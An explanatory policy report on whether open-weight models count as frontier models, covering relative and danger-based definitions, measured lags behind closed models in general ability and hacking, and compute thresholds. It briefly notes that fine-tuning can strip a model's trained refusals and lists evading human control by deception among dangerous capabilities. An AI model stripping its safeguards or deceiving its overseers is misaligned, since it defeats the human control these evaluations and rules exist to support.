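# Open-weight models and the definition of a frontier model: capability, training resources or developer

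## What "frontier model" and "open-weight model" mean

The term "frontier model" can mean either one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time or a model capable enough to threaten public safety. An open-weight model is one that anybody may download, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A model can be both. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written safety rules for frontier models. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by "only several months", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whether the rules cover those open-weight models depends on the definition of "frontier", which nobody has settled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, danger and training compute, and notes that some people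 call the term hype.

### Weights, training and compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the function. A large model has many billions of them. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so a person with a copy of them has the model for most purposes. This is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, puts the weights at the centre of the argument over openness.

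Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller scale, that adjusts a model's finished weights using new and usually specialised data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a general language model that researchers fine-tuned on labelled propaganda to detect more of it. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model.

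Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Laws repeatedly use the figures 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more at 2023 prices. Running a finished model costs vastly less, so many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. The largest models still need data-centre hardware, though, so someone who can download one can't necessarily run it on a laptop.

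### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests through a chat window or a programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The user cannot tell whether one model or several produced the answer. For an open-weight model, the paper requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), an account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. These requirements suit its focus on reproducible science. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) requires only that the weights be publicly available for download. That test is more useful for safety rules because a model's capability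 comes from its weights.

"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", and people often use it loosely. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most frontier models called open source are released without their training data or training code. Anyone who downloads such a model can run and alter it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what data it was trained on. Openness comes in degrees, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, illustrate with four models: Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI made fully open; Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3; OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders can reach only through an interface; and Google's Gopher, which they class as fully closed.

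Older writing may use "open-source" for what most writers now call open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, apply the term to any model that its developer makes freely available online, even under a restrictive licence, so their remarks on open-sourcing apply to open-weight release. Tse and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse such a release once copies are in circulation, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time.

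### Two senses of "frontier"

More commonly, "frontier model" is a relative term for a model at or near the best available at a given date. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, needed a version of this definition to decide who could join. Its *Our mission* page classes a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify even if models deployed within the past year outperform it. The Forum says it deliberately made the test generous to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

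*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best available, judged across a wide range of general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues regard this as close to the Forum's definition, the main difference being that they count whole systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it. Two smaller differences could decide a borderline case. The Forum accepts tests of high-risk capabilities, while Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks. The Forum also compares a candidate only with widely deployed models, so a model that a company keeps for internal use doesn't raise the threshold.

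Both lines move, so a model can qualify one January and drop out by the next even if its weights stay the same. The size of the class also depends on the pace of progress, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If the best score barely rises in a year, very few models qualify, because a model slightly below the best is already more than a year behind. After a year of rapid gains, the range of qualifying scores is wide. The World Internet Conference also expects the boundary to shift with the technology. It defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for compute or parameters.

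People who use the relative sense have been counting open-weight models as frontier for some time. Bommasani and colleagues included the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) named seven frontier models in May 2026, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3. Neither list includes a score or a cut-off, so they are better evidence of how people use the word "frontier" than of how capable those models were.

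The second sense concerns danger. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A tool that only predicts how toxic a compound is would not count as a frontier model, however harmful, because they think more targeted law can deal with it.

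The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows what a model can do. The class therefore has to include models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. In 2023 they did not think that any deployed model had yet reached the level they feared. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding it, but it is enough to meet a definition that says "could". By the spring of 2026, Sexton reports, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of how good they were at hacking.

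A danger threshold does not shift when a competitor releases a better model, but it can shift for other reasons. If hospitals, software vendors and governments improve their defences, a capability that once posed a severe risk may no longer do so. Anderljung and colleagues allow for models to leave the frontier class this way.

Many documents combine the two senses. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes frontier models as cutting-edge, state-of-the-art or highly capable, then adds that they may also have hazardous capabilities. Combining the senses made little practical difference while only the very best models could plausibly be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues themselves suggested looking for potentially dangerous models among those that advance the state of the art. Some of the paper's contributors wanted to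 go further and define the frontier by novelty alone, so that a regulator would not have to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the rules apply to it.

Two invented models show how a model can be "frontier" in one sense but not another. Suppose the best model today scores 100 on a broad set of benchmarks and the best model a year ago scored 80. Alder, a general-purpose model, scores 95. Its developer kept virology and hacking material out of the training data, and thorough testing shows that it offers an attacker nothing they couldn't get from a library. Birch, also general-purpose, scores 60 and is about two years behind. But its developer trained it heavily on laboratory protocols, and it can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen.

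Alder is a frontier model under both relative definitions. Under the danger definition, caution would count it as one until testing is done, but not afterwards. Birch is a frontier model under the danger definition but fails the benchmark test of Brundage and colleagues. They concede that some systems may be dangerous in particular areas despite poor general scores, and suggest that auditors might want separate thresholds for them. Birch could meet the Forum's definition only through the high-risk assessments, if it beat all the older models on them.

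Odd training data can produce a Birch, and so can the passage of time. A model that led the world when it crossed a danger threshold is still above it three years later, long after it has stopped counting as a frontier model under every relative definition. A follower that takes two years to reach the threshold has the full capability too, but does not count as a frontier model when it gets there.

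### Targets, proxies and the three criteria

Neither sense can go straight into a statute. Anderljung and colleagues say that their own definition is too imprecise for regulation. A legislature cares about a target, such as a model's power to help someone kill large numbers of people, but it usually has to write the law around a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure and that correlates with the target. In drink-driving law, the target is impaired driving and the proxy is alcohol in the blood.

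Three kinds of criterion dominate the debate.

- A compute criterion covers a model if its training took more than a set number of FLOP, as the EU, California and New York rules do at least in part.
- A capability criterion covers a model according to how it performs in tests.
- A developer criterion covers a firm according to its revenue, research spending or some similar feature, and reaches models through the firm.

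Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the threshold that best matches their purpose and then judge how practical it is by asking when the quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can run tests only once a model exists, which is too late for any duty about how to choose the training data. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk, but grant that cruder proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies affected.

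A capability criterion must still specify what to measure. General benchmarks come close to measuring the relative frontier, but they are only a proxy for danger and would miss Birch. Tests of weapons knowledge or hacking skill come closer to measuring the danger threshold but provide little evidence about which model is best overall.

### What hangs on the label

Calling a model "frontier" brings extra safety work for its developer. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed that frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts examine the model, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. They also proposed repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for instance every three months. Some of this has since become practice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety plans for frontier models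 in 2025, mostly by choice, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements. The California and New York laws, as Sexton summarises them, require developers to report incidents and publish transparency reports that include risk assessments. Most recently, Brundage and colleagues have called for independent auditors to check companies' safety claims against non-public information, including staff interviews and governance records.

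That audit scheme covers only closed models. Its definition of frontier AI doesn't mention whether the weights are public, but according to the paper, open-weight models raise different problems and only part of the scheme would suit them. So a model can count as frontier AI even if the duties that come with that classification suit it poorly.

Whether near-frontier open-weight models count as frontier models depends on the definition. Under a 12-month relative definition, the best of them qualify because they lag by only several months. Under a definition based on danger, the answer depends on what each model could do. A definition based on compute or developer might exclude a capable model because its training used little compute or its developer is small. Which definition to use is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the rules are for. Someone can agree that the leading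 open-weight models are frontier models in the ordinary sense and still doubt that being near the frontier is a good reason to regulate them.

Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, answer both questions at once. Their framework covers open-weight models whose capabilities "in risk-relevant domains approach or match the current frontier". This standard is still relative, but it applies only to dangerous subjects. It would probably exclude Alder, which has gaps in virology and hacking, but would include Birch, provided that today's best models are not far better at making pathogens.

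## How far open-weight models are behind the best closed models

Most estimates made in 2026 put the leading open-weight models three to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The figure depends on which tests and models the evaluator uses and how they convert scores into months. Other open-weight models are further behind.

### The lag in general ability

Evaluators rarely have every model's score on every benchmark, and a plain average would be too high for a model tested only on the easy ones. Many therefore use item response theory, a method from school testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, describes a simple version in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the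 task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, then scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it, and a model with 400 more points would succeed about ten times in eleven.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most widely used general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. Its points have no natural unit. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 158.

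Epoch estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates, and it averaged four months over the period. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

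The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "not significantly better". Epoch refitted the index on many random resamplings of the benchmark scores and treated an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them, which is a generous rule. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

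For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with it on best estimates alone. But the plausible ranges for the two scores, 148 to 159 and 151 to 161, overlap so much that the models may well count as level under the generous rule.

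An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The rise to four months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the new estimate covers only five months and its confidence interval includes the earlier gap of 7 points.

### Government tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in one dangerous field, hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on websites. The easiest tasks need some technical background, and the eight hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts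 per task.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran both models on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. On long attacks, the headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind V4-Pro is. AISI gives the networks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because a model can stall through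 poor planning as well as poor hacking.

For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It says its setup probably understates the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also says these results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 supports both parts of that caution. Using different tests, CAISI also found the model level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on hacking. It rated GLM-5.2's overall capability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the model was six months behind overall but only four in hacking. In 2025, CAISI had also found DeepSeek's models behind US models.

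### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page, uses 104 billion of them at a time. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for building web interfaces, which The Wire China calls a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot did not publish the weights at launch but promised them by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it has since released them.

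UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and found its cyber capabilities ahead of every earlier open-weight model's but well behind those of the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model gained the power to run any code | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
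| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 made progress on the early stages but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Because the network in "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. They call the results preliminary and don't estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind closed models. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

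Kimi K3 looks much stronger on general tests. It ranked alongside GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Japanese trade site @IT reported this ranking in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, citing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. GPT-5.5 was then about twelve weeks old, so the comparison suggests a lag of around three months. On the Vals Index, which concentrates on practical work, Kimi K3 came tenth.

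The most favourable result comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5, which was only weeks old, on a combination of four benchmarks of coding, research and office work. SemiAnalysis reports that its own staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks. Independent testers' results for Kimi K3 that summer therefore ranged from slightly ahead of a leading closed model to far behind.

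### Later releases

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. By the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) was more modest. It found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index built only from hacking benchmarks, and that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

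Despite that lag, the model could do harm. In a 29 October study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models in general are three to six months behind. It predicts that the Chinese lag will grow to as much as nine months because of tighter US limits on renting advanced chips and new defences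 against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the 93 days Raschka measured.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they test different subjects. Epoch's page on open-weight models also reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks models could handle and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

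| Estimate | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general index | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI | general index | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | visual reasoning | leading models, September 2026 | about 7 months |
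| Raschka | earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Within a subject, the measured gap can depend just as much on the individual benchmark. On a set of mathematics competition problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5 per cent. Both models answered almost every question correctly, so the test could not have shown a large gap even if one existed. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent.

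PortBench also provides evidence about tuning, which means training a model on tasks much like those in a public benchmark. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, based on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is private. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and cites heavier tuning as a plausible reason. Closed developers can tune too, so an index that relies on public tests understates the lag only if open-weight developers tune more. This evidence suggests that they do, but does not prove it.

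Distillation could have a similar effect. A model that learns from another model's answers may become strong in the areas those answers cover and stay weak in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's poor exploit results. This is plausible because closed models often refuse hacking requests and so provide few examples to copy. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation went into Kimi K3, and several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it.

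The comparison also leaves out some closed models, because Epoch scores a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI, however, tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, which was on general release, but 36 points behind Mythos Preview. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would therefore get less hacking help from these models than the scores imply, so the practical gap between open and closed models is smaller than the measured one.

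The measured lag also depends on which dates are used for its start and end. Kimi K3's weights were due up to 11 days after its launch, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai later launched GLM-5.4 without giving a date for its weights. Until the weights come out, GLM-5.4 is in practice a closed model, and an evaluator who uses its launch date as the end of the lag will underestimate the lag.

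The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. An open-weight model four months behind trails by 8 points on an index if the best closed models gain 2 points a month, and by 16 if they gain 4. Something like this may have happened in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a wide gap given that Raschka puts the Kimi model only 93 days behind. A recent jump by the best closed models would explain both figures, but Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that hurt the Chinese models.

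Every figure in months also measures a past lag. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four months, but that doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to reach the next level of ability. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

Cloutier and colleagues are more willing to see a trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and say that the time open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era has halved with each one. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model 8.5 months after that model's release, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three eras are very few to base a trend on, and Cloutier and colleagues chose both the benchmarks and the starting model for each era. They also report that GPT-5.2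 beat Opus 4.5 on their tests and that open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

### Whether a four-month lag meets the 12-month definitions

At launch, the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed models, or six months under Epoch's strict rule. Both gaps are well within the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues set.

The Frontier Model Forum's test compares a model with those already deployed for a year. OpenAI released o3, then its leading model, on 16 April 2025, a year and four days before the release of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and o3 scores 147.3, so Kimi K2.6 passes, though the margin is not large given the uncertainty in both scores.

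The Forum's definition depends only on widely deployed models, so counting restricted closed models makes no difference under it. Counting them could matter under Brundage and colleagues' definition, if "available" includes models that a company has trained but not released. In that case, the true lag is the measured lag plus the time between the end of the matching closed model's training and its release. For example, Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days (about seven months) before its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days (almost four months) before Anthropic released Fable.

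With a wait like the one for Mythos, a measured lag of four months becomes about eight and a lag of six becomes about ten, and both still pass. With a wait like GPT-4's, a lag of four months becomes about 11 and passes narrowly, while a lag of six becomes about 13 and fails. The classification therefore holds for short delays, but a long delay combined with a strict reading of the scores would change it.

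Measuring the lag in a single domain rarely changes whether an open-weight model counts as frontier. Recent estimates for hacking and visual reasoning range from four to seven months, and AISI's longest for 2025 was ten. The doubtful cases are those without an estimate. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model on AISI's simulated network, so its lag there is more than seven months, but how much more is unknown. Kimi K3 never gained full control in ExploitBench, and its lag on that task can't be estimated without knowing when a closed model first succeeded. Such results matter only under the Forum's definition, and only for models that don't already meet it on general ability.

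The result also holds only for a limited time. A model that is four months behind when it comes out, and that nobody improves, will pass Brundage and colleagues' one-year limit about eight months later.

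## Defining the frontier by training compute

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to identify the models they cover. A compute threshold treats open-weight and closed models alike, but the usual one, 10^26 FLOP, probably leaves out some of the most capable open-weight models. Whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on which computations count, and people disagree about that.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

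Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower error also tend to do better on practical tasks, though less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, but scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a larger run can therefore expect a more capable model without knowing exactly what it will be able to do, which is a reason to test it.

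Compute also has practical advantages, which Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can require precautions during the run, such as protecting the weights from theft. Cloud providers can confirm how much was used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at a low rental price, the chips would cost about $7 million to rent for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. A threshold at either level leaves out university laboratories and most small firms.

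### The origin of the 10^26 threshold

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about any training run above that level, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23.

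No model on the market had reached 10^26 at the time, and GPT-4 had used roughly a fifth of that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model known to have exceeded the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations remains in use although the order was revoked. California's legislature put it into SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and then into SB 53, which became law. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds the same figure in New York's law, an Illinois law and a draft federal bill. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25.

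Maldonado argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis. Nobody had measured a danger that begins at 10^26, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gave a rationale in 2024 for a threshold that no model had reached. The most capable models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in the next, larger generation. A regulator could set the threshold just above existing models, test any model that crossed it, and raise it if the tests found nothing alarming. That plan works only if somebody keeps updating the threshold, and the state laws still use the 2023 figure.

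### Estimating a model's compute

For a language model, the standard estimate is:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. N is often called the number of active parameters. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per active weight for each training token. Two are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the weights.

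DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet three months later, Bommasani and colleagues included R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, in their list of frontier models.

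The formula also shows how much data a model of a given size would need to cross each line.

| Model | Active weights | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (as reported) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says that leading models at the time were trained on around 15 trillion tokens, and cites an estimate that the world has 300 trillion tokens of usable text. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 could not reach 10^26 training operations on that stock without repeating text or adding machine-written text.

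The estimate has to use active weights because many large models are mixtures of experts. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, about 27 times as many as it uses at once. Using the total in the formula would put the 10^26 threshold at 6 trillion training tokens instead of the correct 160 trillion. The total does matter for other purposes, such as estimating how much memory a computer needs to run the model.

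The formula covers only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out some of the extra computation that long documents require, and everything the developer does before and after that run. These omissions hardly mattered in 2024. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent.

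Since then, developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating those attempts also takes compute, so an estimate from the formula is a minimum, and a recent model's true total could be much higher.

### Errors in both directions

Developers keep getting more out of the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. That rate may not have held, but a slower one would only delay this result.

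A developer can also build on an existing model. Distillation is the best-known method. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists others from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a finished one. The Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing open models into one that beat each of them on benchmarks, without training anything from scratch. Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* uses this case to show how little compute a new model may need.

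Some capability comes from compute used after training. A model may do better if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* points out that the existing thresholds ignore this compute. The omission matters more for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one decides how much compute to use on each answer, while the developer of a closed model can cap it.

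Hyperdimensional's main argument is about incentives. US banking law regulates banks partly by how much capital they hold, which is workable because banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI companies would try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Heim and Koessler reply that deliberate evasion is hard because a developer with a given algorithm can't cut compute without making the model worse. They regard better algorithms as ordinary progress. That is a fair answer to the charge of evasion, but a model that falls below the threshold because of ordinary progress is just as capable as one whose developer kept it there deliberately.

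Meanwhile, the same sum of money buys more compute each year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation per dollar from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. Companies are also spending more, so models that are nowhere near the best of their time will cross a fixed line. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
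| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

These figures probably understate the number of models a regulator would face. Epoch AI counts only models that are well known, highly cited or otherwise notable, and treats all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. The figures are also projections from May 2025, and the wide range between scenarios shows their uncertainty. Even the lowest projection for 2030 is far above the handful of systems the 2023 order was meant to cover.

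Moving the compute threshold can't correct both errors. It has to rise as the biggest training runs grow if the aim is to cover the relative frontier, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model above a given level of danger, because a dangerous model takes less compute to build each year. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right direction is not obvious. Hyperdimensional describes a dilemma in which a rising threshold would cover only the largest companies while smaller ones reached the same capabilities soon afterwards, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry. A rising threshold would miss open-weight models that follow the leaders by a few months and use less compute.

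### What counts as training compute

Developers and regulators have no agreed method of counting training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that recounting after each change would be a heavy burden because many different firms may fine-tune the same model many times. A recital to the EU AI Act (explanatory text at the front of the law) also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model wrote).

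In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project. They mainly criticize the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidance, which, by their account, excludes discarded branches of development. They warn that a narrow count would encourage companies to shift work into whatever the rules exempt.

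| Activity | Heim and Koessler | EU recital | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning to improve capability | does not count | counts | counts |
| Generating synthetic data | does not count | counts | counts |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | does not count | not named | counts |
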